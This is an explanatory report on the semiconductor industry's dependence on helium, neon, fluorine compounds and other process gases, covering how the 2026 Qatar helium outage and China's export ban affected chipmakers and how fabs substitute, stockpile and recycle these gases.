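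EUV machines depend on helium for leak detection. Their vacuum has to be extremely tight, and Pfeiffer Vacuum's *EUV (Extreme Ultra Violet) Lithography* describes helium detectors as the way to check it. A fab without helium could probably keep a working EUV machine running for a while, but would have trouble testing it after a repair that broke the vacuum. More urgently, the fab could no longer etch many of the wafers the machine printed.

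In older DUV lithography, many lasers used helium to purge their optics, at 80 to 160 cubic metres a year each. In 2014 the Japanese laser maker Gigaphoton announced a way to use nitrogen instead, according to Photonics Media's *Gigaphoton Develops Helium-Free Laser Purge Process* (2014). Gigaphoton estimated that all such lasers together used about 100,000 cubic metres a year, or about 0.05% of today's helium production.

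### What could replace it

| Use | Possible replacement | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling wafers during etching | Argon, on some machines | Removes less heat |
| Cooling wafers in load locks | Nitrogen | Slower, so fewer wafers an hour |
| Diluting plasma | Argon | Changes how the plasma etches |
| Carrying reactants | Argon, nitrogen or hydrogen | Nitrogen and hydrogen can react with some films |
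| Purging | Nitrogen | Usually none |
| Finding leaks | Hydrogen diluted with nitrogen | Less sensitive |

Wafers can be cooled with argon instead of helium, since the Japanese instrument maker HORIBA, in *Wafer Back Side Cooling System*, recommends its flow controller for both gases. But a fab that switched to argon would have to reduce the plasma power or accept a hotter wafer, and then test the process again. It could not do this quickly, because hundreds of steps use helium. Experts often say that nothing can replace helium for cooling wafers, but Jong-hwan Lee, a professor of semiconductor devices at Sangmyung University in South Korea, made a narrower claim to Chan, that there is no viable replacement under current manufacturing processes.

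Neon is inert and conducts heat better than argon. Moses Chan, a physicist at Penn State University, told Marketplace that neon might cost 10,000 times as much as helium. Even if that estimate is too high, there isn't enough neon to replace helium. The world produces about 800,000 cubic metres of neon a year, around one-fiftieth of the volume of helium that chipmakers use.

Fabs already use other gases where helium is easy to replace. They purge mostly with nitrogen, which a large fab can extract from air in a plant next door. Air contains too little helium for fabs to obtain it this way.

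### How much fabs use

Chipmaking uses about a fifth of the world's helium, or 40 million cubic metres a year, by the usual estimate. *Helium Summit* (Burgess, 2025) reports that Lita Shon-Roy, head of the consultancy Techcet, told an industry conference in October 2025 that the share was 21% and that chipmaking had overtaken MRI scanners in helium use for the first time. TechInsights, in *Electronic Gases Market Set to Reach $6.81B in 2026*, also gives about 21%, and CBS says one-fifth. All three may be repeating the same estimate. Quinn-Barabanov puts the share at about a quarter, which would be 48 million cubic metres.

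A fifth is a plausible but rough estimate of chipmaking's share of world helium use, and official data can't settle the figure. The US Geological Survey breaks down helium use only for the United States, where it puts chips, optical fibre and controlled atmospheres together at 17%. The Semiconductor Industry Association put chips alone at 9% of US use in 2016. The world share should be higher because most chips are made in Asia.

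Figures for a single fab are much less reliable. AIchemist Vaults' *EUV helium consumption* gives 5,000 to 20,000 cubic metres a month for a fab with EUV machines. The page is machine-written and credits the industry group SEMI, so the range is at best a rough guide. 40 million cubic metres would supply about 170 fabs for a year at the top of the range and about 670 at the bottom. The world has a few hundred large fabs, so the range is at least the right order of magnitude. At the base price, 20,000 cubic metres a month would cost less than $3 million a year, which is very little for a leading-edge fab.

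It would also be less than one container of liquid a month. Chipmakers still keep months of supply rather than years, partly because liquid helium boils off. In 2013 Carolyn Duran of Intel told the US Senate that cylinders of helium lose about 1% of their gas a day, though that rate is more typical of tanks of liquid, since sealed steel cylinders lose far less. A fab can use the gas that boils off, but only as fast as its machines need it. If a tank loses 1% a day, a fab can store up to 100 days of supply without waste, because the daily loss then equals the daily use. Beyond that, it is paying for helium that escapes. Better insulation or equipment to liquefy the gas again would raise the limit.

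### Recovering used helium

A fab can recover helium most easily where it is nearly pure. Lose, Gerristead and Cho (2009), in *Helium Recovery From Semiconductor Cluster Tools*, a patent application from the gas company BOC, describe a system for load locks. The exhaust contains a lot of helium while a wafer is cooling and very little at other times, so a valve switches between two pipes:

1. When a wafer enters, the valve connects the exhaust to the recovery pipe.
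2. Helium cools the wafer. The pump then sends the helium to a buffer tank, together with the gas that flushes it out.
3. When the wafer leaves, the valve switches back, and the exhaust goes to the fab's ordinary waste-gas treatment.
4. A compressor sends the stored gas to a purifier, which separates the helium. The fab can use it again, liquefy it or sell it.

A machine with many chambers may need too many valves switching at different times. In that case, the application suggests sending all the exhaust to recovery, which is simpler but gives the purifier a more dilute mixture.

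Helium from etching and deposition is harder to recover. In etching, helium leaks past the edge of the wafer and mixes with the etching gases, many of them toxic or corrosive. In deposition, helium used as a carrier gas leaves the chamber with unused reactants. A fab would have to clean these streams before it could purify the small amount of helium in them, so they usually go to waste treatment. Helium that technicians spray around seals escapes into the room.

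Published recovery rates can mislead because they may measure different things. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies are developing systems with rates of up to 98%. That probably describes how much of the incoming helium the purifier saves. The amount of fresh helium a fab needs also depends on how much it captures in the first place:

Fresh helium needed = total use × (1 − share captured × purifier yield)

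If a fab captures 60% of its helium and the purifier recovers 98% of that, the fab still has to buy about 41% of what it uses.

TSMC's reported helium recovery rate of 80% to 90% is high if it applies to all the helium in its fabs. A fab that recovers 80% needs twice as much fresh helium as one that recovers 90%. Other chipmakers seem to recover less. In Silicon Semiconductor's *IDTechEx looks at sustainable helium use*, the research firm IDTechEx treats recycling as something chipmakers could still learn from other industries.

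The Semiconductor Industry Association said in 2023 that chipmakers had extremely limited opportunities to use helium more efficiently. It was then asking the government to protect their helium supply, so it had reason to understate how much they could save. TechInsights reports that Samsung has since been investing in faster adoption of its own recycling system, HeRS. This suggests that at least one of the largest users still had room to improve.

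## The helium shortage of 2026: what was predicted and what happened

In March 2026, war in the Persian Gulf stopped helium production in Qatar, which had been providing about a third of the world's supply. Some analysts warned that chip factories might have to slow down or close. The shortage lasted into December, but chipmakers' use of wafers grew through the summer.

The outage is a better test of a supply cutoff than China's gallium ban, which buyers evaded by going through third countries. They couldn't do that with Qatar's helium because the state gas company, QatarEnergy, had stopped producing it.

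### How Qatar's helium supply stopped

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf, nearly stopped. On 2 March drones launched from Iran hit QatarEnergy's gas and helium complex at Ras Laffan. The company stopped producing LNG "and associated products" the same day, according to S&P Global. It declared force majeure on 4 March, according to OE Digital's *QatarEnergy Declares Force Majeure with LNG Production Still on Hold* (2026). This legal step excuses a seller from its contracts when events outside its control prevent delivery.

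Accounts differ on whether the drones or the blocked strait caused the shutdown. CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* says the strait's closure in February trapped the helium, and treats the strikes on Ras Laffan as a later setback. The Middle East Forum's *Why the Iran-Israel War Matters for the World's Helium Supply* (2026) says QatarEnergy had to stop because storage and shipping capacity filled up. The drones are the more likely cause, because the company halted only two days into the war, which left very little time for the tanks at the world's largest LNG plant to fill.

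The strait's closure explains why the outage lasted so long. By June QatarEnergy was ready to restart LNG production and could have reached its remaining capacity within a month, according to Zawya's *QatarEnergy ready to restart LNG output, reach current capacity in one month*. In September its chief executive, Saad al-Kaabi, said the company was making very little LNG but could return to normal within weeks of the strait reopening, according to EnterpriseAM's *QatarEnergy is lining up new LNG capacity and a dozen empty carriers* (2026).

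Iranian missiles hit Ras Laffan again on 18 and 19 March. They damaged two of its 14 LNG production lines, and QatarEnergy expected repairs to take three to five years, according to S&P Global's *QatarEnergy expects 3-5 years to repair LNG facilities after strikes* (2026). Some reports made it sound as if the whole outage could last that long. Axios' *Iran war deflates critical helium production supplies* (2026) said disruptions could last three to five years. *The Iran war may have triggered the next global supply shock*, by the investment research firm Edison, called the shortage more dangerous than earlier ones because repairs would take years.

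The lines that need long repairs produce only a small part of Qatar's helium. QatarEnergy put the loss from them at 8.8 million cubic metres a year, or 14% of its helium exports, according to The Energy Year's *Attacks to slash Qatar's LNG exports by 17%, revenues by $20 billion*. That is less than 5% of world production. The world surplus before the war was larger, at about 14 million cubic metres a year, according to figures in Lichtenberg (2026), *The AI economy runs on helium*. The missile damage alone would therefore probably not have caused a shortage.

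### Which chipmakers relied on Qatar

South Korea got 64.7% of its helium from Qatar in 2025. Taiwan may have been even more exposed. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Qatar supplied nearly 88% of Taiwan's rare-gas imports in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier.

Firstpost gives a much lower figure for Taiwan, about 30%. Hsiao's number includes other rare gases, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The lower figure may come from confusing helium with natural gas, since Taiwan gets about a third of its LNG from Qatar. If Hsiao is right, Taiwan, where TSMC is based, entered the shortage with a less diverse helium supply than South Korea.

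American chipmakers were in a better position. Intel and Micron get most of their helium from US sources, according to *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* (Hutcheson, 2026), an edition of TechInsights' newsletter.

The loss did not affect Asian fabs immediately, because containers that had left Qatar before the war kept arriving for several weeks. But about 200 others were stuck in the Middle East, and the consultant Phil Kornbluth told Chan that the worst of the shortage would probably come while distributors moved containers to other producers.

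### The forecasts

Two short deadlines shaped the early coverage, neither of which measured how long a fab could keep running. One, the "two-week clock" in a Tom's Hardware headline, came from Kornbluth's warning about how soon distributors might have to reorganise their deliveries.

The other was the 48-day limit on shipping containers, which Edison cited as a reason nobody can stockpile liquid helium indefinitely. Counted from the shutdown, that limit ran out on 19 April. But it doesn't apply to the far larger amounts suppliers keep in salt caverns.

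Other forecasts from March and April dealt more directly with chip production:

- Fitch, a credit-rating agency, called South Korea particularly vulnerable because of its dependence on Qatar, Chan reported.
- Cameron Johnson of the consultancy Tidal Wave Solutions said chip companies might slow production or eventually shut it down, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax (2026).
- Qatar's state-backed financial centre, QFC (2026), said chipmaking could face "meaningful constraints" if the disruption lasted through the end of the summer.
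- Moody's, another rating agency, warned on 22 April that the shortage threatened the supply chains behind AI, though it thought companies were managing for the time being, according to Lichtenberg.
- Hutcheson had predicted on 27 March that the shortage would have little effect on chip sales.
- Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026) agreed on 23 April. It expected chipmakers to outbid other industries, find other sources, and draw on reserves and recycling. It also warned that a longer war would increase the strain.

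### What happened to chip production

The outage lasted far longer than Kornbluth's best case of about six weeks and ran past the end of summer, as in QFC's scenario. Chipmakers still avoided the broad constraints that QFC had feared, and that can't have been because the outage was short.

TSMC said in April that it did not expect material supply to affect its operations in the near term. In mid-May, ten weeks into the outage, Hutcheson found no measurable effect on the industry's sales or production. Chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had still avoided broad disruption at the end of July, according to *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026). In early November, Marketplace reported no known plant closures.

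Chipmakers have reason to reassure investors and customers, but wafer volumes provide a measure that doesn't depend on their statements. Hardwareluxx's *KI-Boom erreicht den Wafermarkt* (2026) reports that monthly volumes of 300-millimetre wafers, the size that leading-edge fabs use, rose from about 7.8 million in the first quarter to about 9 million in the third, about 13% more than a year earlier. These figures count wafers rather than working chips, so the increase could partly reflect a small rise in defects or some restocking. But fabs that were closing for lack of helium would not have needed 15% more wafers within six months.

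Memory chips did run short in 2026, but not because of helium. The Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* attributes the shortage to demand from AI data centres and a lack of factories. SK hynix has sold out its high-bandwidth memory through 2029, and its finance chief, Kim Woo-hyun, said in October that supply would probably lag behind demand through 2030. A memory maker whose output is already sold would lose far more by leaving a machine idle than by paying more for helium.

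GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker, gave one of the few cost estimates. It expected to lose about half a percentage point of profit margin in each quarter of 2026, or $5 million for every $1 billion of sales. The company was describing its efforts to secure supplies, so the estimate may include costs unrelated to helium.

### Where the shortage hurt

Smaller companies had trouble within weeks. In late March, Jerry Zhang, head of China sales at VAT, a Swiss maker of components for the chip industry, told Reuters that the helium shortage was already affecting production at VAT and other companies. Transport delays were making it worse. This is the clearest public case of lost production in the chip supply chain, though Zhang did not say how much output VAT had lost.

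Axios reported that by April distributors were telling some customers to expect only half their normal supply. A magnetic resonance laboratory at the University of Chicago was one of those limited to half. Its manager, Joe Sachleben, told CBS News that the laboratory had to decide which machines to sacrifice, because the magnets break if the liquid helium around them runs too low. He found a second supplier, but in the autumn that supplier warned that it was about to run out.

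Chipmakers weren't guaranteed full deliveries of helium. Polar Semiconductor, which makes chips near Minneapolis for cars, data centres and the military, buys helium from three suppliers. One of them rationed Polar's supply, and the other two helped it keep running. Polar's president, Surya Iyer, said 40% to 50% of the fab's machines use helium and the whole plant would shut down without it.

Spot prices for helium had doubled by 21 March and tripled by October. The increase shows that the shortage was real, but fabs buy mainly under contract, so spot prices do not show what most of them paid.

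### Why chipmakers got enough helium

Chipmaking uses only about a fifth of the world's helium, so other users can absorb even a very large loss if chipmakers are served first. In 2025 the world produced about 190 million cubic metres, of which chipmakers used about 40 million and everyone else 150 million. Without Qatar's 63 million, 127 million is left. If chipmakers still get their 40 million, everyone else gets 87 million, 42% less than in 2025.

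The table repeats this calculation for other cases. The last row assumes that Wyoming, which supplies about 20% of the world's helium, stops producing as well.

| Case | World output left (million cubic metres a year) | Left for other users | Cut for other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 190 | 150 | None |
| Only the damaged lines in Qatar are out | 181 | 141 | 6% |
| All of Qatar is out | 127 | 87 | 42% |
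| Qatar and Wyoming are out | 89 | 49 | 67% |

The calculation is crude, because it ignores stocks and assumes all production could reach any buyer. But a 42% cut is close to the 50% cut that the Chicago laboratory and some other customers faced. The average cut was probably smaller, since producers had a surplus before the war and suppliers drew on helium stored in their caverns.

In a shortage, distributors decide which of their contract customers get less helium. Kornbluth had expected them to supply chipmakers and hospitals first. Chipmakers could also pay more than most other users because helium is a small part of a chip's cost, but price was probably not the main reason they got priority.

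Helium stocks also helped, but they were too small to cover the whole period. Reuters reported that South Korea had enough helium until at least June, and according to press reports TSMC had enough for a little more than two months. If Qatar supplied 88% of Taiwan's helium, a two-month stock would have run out by about July, even with the containers already at sea when the war began. Wafer volumes kept rising after that, so Taiwan must have found new supplies.

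Most of the new supplies seem to have come from the United States. By mid-July it was the leading source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). US helium exports rose 70% after the war began, according to Census Bureau data cited by CBS News. If the data measure volume, exports rose from 38 million cubic metres a year to an annual rate of about 65 million, and the extra 27 million would replace a little over two-fifths of Qatar's output. If they measure value, part of the rise may reflect higher prices.

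Kornbluth told Axios in April that other sources could eventually make up more than half of the loss, once containers were in the right places. The American figures suggest he was roughly right. Asian fabs may have switched faster than he first feared because they had already approved helium from Exxon's American plant as well as from Qatar, so they could buy more from Exxon without testing a new supplier.

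How much recycling contributed is less clear. TSMC's high recovery rate leaves it with less helium to replace when a supplier fails. But a fab that recycled most of its helium before the war still lost the same share of its purchases as one that recycled nothing. To stretch a reduced supply, it has to raise its recovery rate further, and going from 80% to 85% would cut the helium it needs to buy by a quarter. Samsung's faster rollout of recycling may help more in later shortages than it did in this one.

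Oxford Economics was therefore right about the outcome and largely right about the reasons. Hutcheson credits the industry's supply managers, whom he calls the best in the world. They surely helped, but so did the fact that most helium normally goes to buyers outside the chip industry.

### What could still stop a fab

The greatest danger for Asian fabs is now an interruption to helium production in the United States. If Wyoming stopped producing while Qatar was still offline, chipmakers would need 45% of the world's remaining supply. They would compete for it with hospitals, weapons makers and rocket companies, some of which have as strong a claim. Asian fabs would also have lost both of the sources they had traditionally approved, so they would have to test new suppliers while their stocks ran down.

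The caverns could also run low. American production can't grow quickly, so much of the extra helium for export must be coming from storage or from American users who now get less. Richard Brook, a former Air Liquide executive, told CBS News that how long this can last depends partly on how much suppliers can still recover from the caverns.

Underused plants elsewhere can do little to ease the shortage quickly. Algeria can extract 50 million cubic metres of helium a year but produced only 11 million in 2025, because its LNG plants run at less than 40% of capacity, according to Algérie360's *Recomposition du marché mondial de l'hélium* (2026). The unused capacity could replace more than half of Qatar's output if Algeria had enough gas to use it. In Russia, the large Amur plant has been running below capacity under sanctions. Moody's thinks lifting the sanctions could increase supply significantly,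 but it doesn't know how soon.

A government can also keep its country's helium at home, and then a foreign fab can't get it however much it offers.

### China's export ban

The war eased and then intensified again over the summer. The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire in April and extended it in mid-June, when Iran also lifted its blockade of the strait. Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared the strait closed again on 20 June, according to MarineLink's *Qatari LNG Carriers Re-Enter Hormuz as Traffic Through Strait Slumps* (2026). An attack on a Qatari tanker in early July stopped Qatar's LNG shipments through the strait for more than three weeks, according to gCaptain's *Qatar Sends First LNG Shipment Through Hormuz in Three Weeks* (2026). The United States resumed large-scale strikes on Iran on the night of 8 July.

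Two days later China banned helium exports with immediate effect. Commerce ministry spokesman He Yadong said the temporary ban was meant to "safeguard domestic supply" and that China would adjust it as conditions changed (Nurmamat, 2026, *Helium squeeze*).

The official explanation is plausible. China imports more than 85% of its helium, and in recent years more than half of those imports have come from Qatar. China produces less than 2% of the world's supply, so withholding its output would put little pressure on other countries, unlike its controls on gallium or rare earths. It had already curbed exports of fuel, fertiliser and sulphuric acid to prevent shortages at home, according to The Straits Times' *China temporarily bans helium exports as US-Iran tensions flare again* (2026). Chinese chipmakers also need more helium as the country's AI companies turn to domestic processors.

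China's export ban did affect buyers abroad, because Chinese companies had been reselling some of the Russian helium they imported, including to Europe. Some European buyers may have been using these resales to get around the European Union's ban on Russian helium. The rest of the world lost less supply than China stopped exporting, because the helium that stayed in China reduced the amount Chinese buyers needed from elsewhere.

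Most of Russia's helium goes to China, so it helps Chinese fabs more than the fabs that make Nvidia's chips. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have turned to the United States instead, and Wang warns that they have replaced one concentrated source with another. American helium doesn't have to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, but an American export limit would now hurt these countries as much as an accident in Wyoming would.

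### Helium returns to a US critical list

In October the US Department of Energy said it would add helium to its list of critical materials. A material qualifies if it is essential for an energy technology and its supply is at high risk. Helium had been on the government's 2018 list of critical minerals but came off after a few years of steady supply, according to Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'*.

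Maura Garvey of Intelligas Consulting told Marketplace that the listing could open up more government funding and perhaps speed up permits. It doesn't create a stockpile to replace the old federal reserve. Kornbluth says money is the biggest hurdle for new producers because they have no income yet. In Minnesota, the start-up Pulsar Helium has drilled seven wells into a deposit where helium is the main product rather than a by-product. Its president, Cliff Cain, expects it will take years to get the gas to market.

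### The position in early December

Qatar's LNG exports have partly recovered. The country was on course to ship 3.3 million tonnes in November, about half its prewar monthly volume, mostly on tankers that had switched off their tracking signals, according to The National's *Qatar LNG exports hit highest level since war began* (2026). Bloomberg detected heat at nine of the 14 production lines in satellite images, according to Soha's *Xuất khẩu LNG của Qatar đạt mức cao nhất* (2026).

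If the helium units are running too, half the usual LNG output could yield about 2.6 million cubic metres of helium a month. Exporting it would still require ship operators willing to carry the containers through the strait. In early November, Marketplace still described about 30% of world supply as cut off. It isn't clear whether the helium units were damaged, and Ras Laffan did not answer CBS News' questions about them.

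On 5 December al-Kaabi said the two damaged LNG lines should be back by mid to late 2029. Cabral (2026) presents this as good news in *QatarEnergy's damaged facilities to be back online ahead of schedule*, and the date is near the short end of the original estimate. *Qatar to begin LNG production from North Field East expansion* (Arab News) reports that the force majeure on those lines will last until the repairs are finished, and that QatarEnergy will keep extending its other force majeure declarations depending on conditions in the strait. The company also expects to start the first of four new lines in the first half of 2027, but their output will have to pass through the same strait.

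Kornbluth told Marketplace in October that the shortage would probably end "tomorrow" if the strait opened. That is a little optimistic, since the plants would need weeks to return to normal, and the helium would take several more weeks to reach Asia. But he is right that recovery depends much more on shipping than on the repairs.

On 4 December Oman LNG announced a helium project at Sur with a capacity of 1,000 tonnes a year, according to MEED's *Oman LNG announces helium project* (2026). Sur is on Oman's coast outside the Gulf, so shipments from the planned plant would avoid the strait. Its capacity is equivalent to about 6 million cubic metres of gas a year, or a tenth of what Qatar produced in 2025.

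## Neon, fluorine compounds and other process gases

Neon, like helium, is a by-product, but it comes from air, so every country has the raw material. The equipment to separate and purify it is scarce. Fabs also need many gases that chemical companies make from fluorine, tungsten or bromine. Carl Jackson, who has worked in specialty gases for more than 25 years, says in ChinaTalk's *The Chemistry of Chips* that a typical fab uses 60 or 70 process gases. He thinks a fab in Taiwan probably gets them from at least four or five other countries.

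### From steelworks to laser

Air contains 0.0018% neon. An air separation plant cools and compresses air until its main gases condense one after another. Neon and helium stay gaseous longest and come off with the nitrogen as a crude mixture that is about half neon. A second plant purifies the neon to more than 99.999%.

Only very large air separation plants can recover neon profitably. JRC's *Rare Gases (Krypton, Neon, Xenon)* (2022), a briefing from the European Commission's research service, puts the minimum at about 1,000 tonnes of oxygen a day. A plant of that size takes in air containing about 22,000 cubic metres of neon a year. Steelworks that blow oxygen through molten iron often have a plant this big.

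Larger air separation plants also cost less per unit of capacity. According to R&D World, construction cost rises with only about the two-thirds power of capacity, so a plant ten times as large costs less than five times as much to build. The Soviet Union fitted the oxygen plants at its steel mills with equipment to capture neon, krypton and xenon. Ukraine inherited many of these plants, and its companies learned to purify neon for lasers.

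A DUV laser sends an electric discharge through a mixture of argon, fluorine and neon. Argon and fluorine atoms briefly join into an excited molecule, which gives off ultraviolet light as it breaks apart. Some older machines use krypton instead of argon. Neon makes up as much as 95% of the mixture and acts as a buffer that keeps the discharge working well. Replacing the neon with helium makes the laser perform much worse.

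The neon comes out unchanged, but fluorine reacts with the inside of the laser and impurities build up, so the laser has to replace some of its gas regularly. A fab can therefore save neon by replacing the gas less often, or by cleaning and reusing it.

### The shocks of 2014 and 2022

Ukraine supplied about 70% of chipmakers' neon in 2014, according to *Ukraine, Neon, and Semiconductors*, a briefing by US International Trade Commission analysts DeCarlo and Goodman (2022). After Russia occupied Crimea that year, neon shipments ran late and prices reportedly rose by more than 600%.

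Ukraine's customs data show a slower and smaller increase. Its exports of rare gases averaged $52 a cubic metre in 2013, $51 in 2014 and $174 in 2015. These figures mix neon with krypton and xenon, and many buyers had long-term contracts, so the average could lag well behind the spot price.

JRC reports that laser makers responded by changing their software and recycling gas, which cut neon use by 25% to 70%. A given stock then lasts 1.3 to 3.3 times as long. Some chipmakers also found other suppliers, and by 2022 Ukraine's share of the world market had fallen to about 50%.

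Two companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, accounted for most of that share. Together they made 45% to 54% of the world's chip-grade neon, according to TechCentral's *Neon gas crisis threatens world's chip supplies* (2022). Both stopped production after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Ingas had been purifying crude neon from Russian steelworks, and Russian plants reportedly began releasing their neon into the air because they had nowhere to store it.

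The market was already tight because China had shut steel mills to reduce pollution before the Winter Olympics. Chinese neon prices quadrupled in the first two months of 2022 and then rose tenfold in March. The JRC warned of a possibly severe disruption because new capacity would take one to three years to build and a fab could need more than a year to approve a new source.

However, no major chipmaker reported closing a fab for lack of neon. South Korean companies had built up stocks before the war, according to Asia Business Daily's *Despite the Russia-Ukraine Conflict, the Impact on Korean Semiconductors is 'Minimal'*, and only 28% of the country's neon imports in 2021 came from Ukraine and Russia. ASML got about 20% of its neon from the region.

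The earlier savings also helped, but fabs could not repeat them. SPIE's *Supplying noble gases for photonics in war time* gives the same range of 25% to 70% for the industry's response to the invasion, but JRC traces those figures to the 2015 shortage. Lichtenberg reported that, according to Moody's, the 2022 shock did lead fabs to invest more in recycling.

Chinese gas probably made the biggest difference for South Korea. China's share of the value of Korean neon, krypton and xenon imports rose from 16.7% in 2021 to 68.1% in the first seven months of 2023, according to KED Global's *Korea's heavy dependence on China for raw materials deepens* (2023).

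### Who supplies neon now

China is probably the largest neon producer today, but no official source gives national shares. JRC found that China had 52% of the world's neon refineries, but it used 2018 data and counted plants rather than output. PolicyRisk, an anonymous online compilation whose figures are only a rough guide, estimates that Chinese companies had about 38% of the market by 2024 and Cryoin 5%.

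South Korea has meanwhile started producing its own neon. The steelmaker POSCO and the gas company TEMC opened the country's first neon plant in January 2022. It can make 22,000 cubic metres a year, about 16% of Korean demand, according to Asia Business Daily's *POSCO Achieves Localization of Production Facilities and Technology*. KED Global reported that SK hynix began using Korean neon that April, soon got 40% of its neon from domestic supply, and aimed for 100% by the end of 2024.

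A much larger plant followed in June 2026. It can purify 130,000 cubic metres of neon, krypton and xenon a year, enough for about 52% of the Korean chip industry's demand, according to POSCO (2026). According to *POSCO ramps up push into industrial gas sector* (Jhoo, 2026), the Chinese equipment company Zhongtai owns 24.9% of the operator. But the crude gas comes from POSCO's own steelworks, so a Chinese export ban would not cut it off.

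China supplied over half of South Korea's noble gases in 2022 but only 3.3% in the first five months of 2026, and its share in Japan fell from nearly 28% to 3.6%, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN. These figures may overstate how much dependence on China has fallen, because they include helium, which became much more expensive in 2026. China's share by value could have shrunk even if Korean fabs were buying as much Chinese neon as before.

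POSCO opened its new gas plant together with an electric arc furnace. Such furnaces use much less oxygen than the older kind, so widespread adoption could leave steelmakers with less neon to sell. Chipmakers could still pay gas companies to capture neon at other large oxygen plants. JRC found that 40% of the relevant steel capacity in the European Union was not linked to rare-gas production.

### Krypton and xenon

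Krypton and xenon come from the same kind of plant but are much rarer. Producing one cubic metre of xenon takes more than 10 million cubic metres of air. Memory makers use both gases to etch the deep, narrow holes in 3D NAND, the layered flash memory used for storage. Satellite makers also buy them as propellant, and window makers use krypton as insulation.

Before the war, Ukraine produced about 40% of the world's krypton and 30% of its xenon, according to SPIE. South Korea bought nearly half its supply of each from Ukraine and Russia. It then turned to China, whose share of Korean xenon imports rose from 9.2% in 2021 to 67.1% in the first seven months of 2023. A new shortage would affect data-centre storage more than accelerators, because the high-bandwidth memory in accelerators is a different kind of chip from the memory used for storage.

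### Hydrogen fluoride and Japan's 2019 controls

Fabs use hydrogen fluoride, often dissolved in water as hydrofluoric acid, to strip oxide films and metal contamination from wafers. Chemical companies make it by heating fluorspar, a calcium fluoride mineral, with sulphuric acid:

CaF₂ + H₂SO₄ → 2HF + CaSO₄

Making a kilogram of anhydrous (water-free) hydrogen fluoride takes about 2 kilograms of fluorspar and 2.5 kilograms of sulfuric acid. China mines more than half of the world's fluorspar and is the largest exporter of anhydrous hydrogen fluoride. Other companies, many in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, purify it for fabs.

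In July 2019 Japan used its position in purification to put pressure on South Korea. It began requiring individual export licences for hydrogen fluoride, photoresists used in EUV lithography, and fluorinated polyimide, a plastic film used in displays. Japan cited security concerns, but South Korea saw the move as retaliation for court rulings ordering Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for wartime forced labour.

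Japan had been supplying over 40% of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride, and the controls cut off 87.9% of the supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory makers brace for hydrogen fluoride pricing shock*, which cites a Centre for Economic Policy Research report. The 87.9% must refer to Japan's shipments, not to all of South Korea's supply, in which case South Korea lost a little over a third of its total.

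Samsung and SK hynix kept their fabs running by drawing on stocks, buying more from other countries and approving Korean suppliers faster than usual. Soulbrain, a Korean chemical company, expanded its production of high-purity hydrofluoric acid within months, and SK Materials began making hydrogen fluoride gas in 2020. Japan lifted the controls in 2023, after its producers had lost much of their Korean business.

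South Korea replaced Japanese purification but came to rely more on Chinese feedstock. China's share of Korean hydrogen fluoride imports rose from 51% in 2019 to 75% in 2020 and 78% in early 2022, according to *South Korea's reliance on Chinese semiconductor raw materials surges*, an article reposted on a gas vendor's website.

That dependence became expensive in 2026, when the war in the Middle East made sulphuric acid scarce and an accident shut fluorspar mines in China's Zhejiang province. By mid-April hydrogen fluoride cost up to 130% more than at the start of the year. Soulbrain and two other Korean processors expected to pass the increase on to Samsung and SK hynix by early July.

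The acid shortage is a simpler explanation than Chinese pressure for most of the rise in hydrogen fluoride prices, since acid makes up over half the production cost and its price jumped 27% in one week in April. Some commentators do see Chinese pressure behind the rise, and Global Semi Research, an investor newsletter, describes China as using its strength in fluorine and tungsten as a geopolitical tool. China did restrict acid exports, but it was short of acid at home.

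Demand is also rising. Zafar (2026) reports in *Hydrofluoric Acid Prices Climb* that analysts expect chip packaging to add pressure through 2027. He says Formosa Daikin, a Taiwanese-Japanese joint venture, dominates the market. Chinese companies are also moving from crude material to purer grades. Wang (2026) reports in *Befar begins production of 6N hydrogen fluoride gas for chipmaking* that the chemical company Befar started making the gas in July, with a claimed purity of 99.9999% (6N).

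Powell argues in *Ever heard of Fluorspar?* that China's own fabs will use more of these gases and leave less for export, even without a political decision to cut anyone off. This is plausible in the long term, though new Chinese gas plants could also leave more for export.

### Nitrogen trifluoride

When a machine deposits a film on a wafer, some of the film settles on the chamber walls. It would eventually flake off and ruin wafers, so fabs clean the chamber with nitrogen trifluoride, which chemical companies make from ammonia and fluorine. A plasma breaks the gas apart, and the fluorine turns the film on the walls into a vapour that the machine can pump out. The process destroys the gas, so the fab can't recycle it.

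Large producers include SK Specialty in South Korea and Peric in China. The consultancy TECHCET, in *Supply Tightening Expected for Specialty Electronic Gases* (2022), forecast that demand could outgrow supply by 2025 or 2026. Japan then lost capacity in two ways. One was a fire in August 2025 at the Shibukawa nitrogen trifluoride plant of Kanto Denka, a Japanese chemical company. The company was still issuing notices about the fire in November, according to a list of its disclosures kept by Daiwa Investor Relations.

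Mitsui Chemicals decided to stop making NF3, with production due to end in March 2026. It blamed overseas price competition and higher material and energy costs, according to Gas Review's *Mitsui Chemicals withdraws from NF3 business*. Low prices can therefore leave buyers with fewer suppliers well before a shortage begins.

### Tungsten hexafluoride

Chipmakers use tungsten hexafluoride to fill holes too narrow for most other methods. The gas flows into the hole and reacts with hydrogen, leaving solid tungsten behind:

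WF₆ + 3H₂ → W + 6HF

The tungsten connects transistors to their wiring and forms the conducting layers in 3D NAND, where a 200-layer design needs about 200 deposition cycles per wafer.

Producers make the gas from high-purity tungsten powder and fluorine. China supplies over 80% of the world's tungsten, but South Korean and Japanese companies make much of the gas. The Russian news site CNews (2026) gives these annual capacities:

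| Producer | Country | Tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Peric | China | 2,200 |
| SK Specialty | South Korea | 2,000 |
| Kanto Denka | Japan | 1,400 |
| Foosung | South Korea | 900 |

Processors with features below 7 nanometres and flash memory with more than 200 layers need this gas to be at least 99.9999% pure. For chips between 28 and 14 nanometres, 99.999% is enough.

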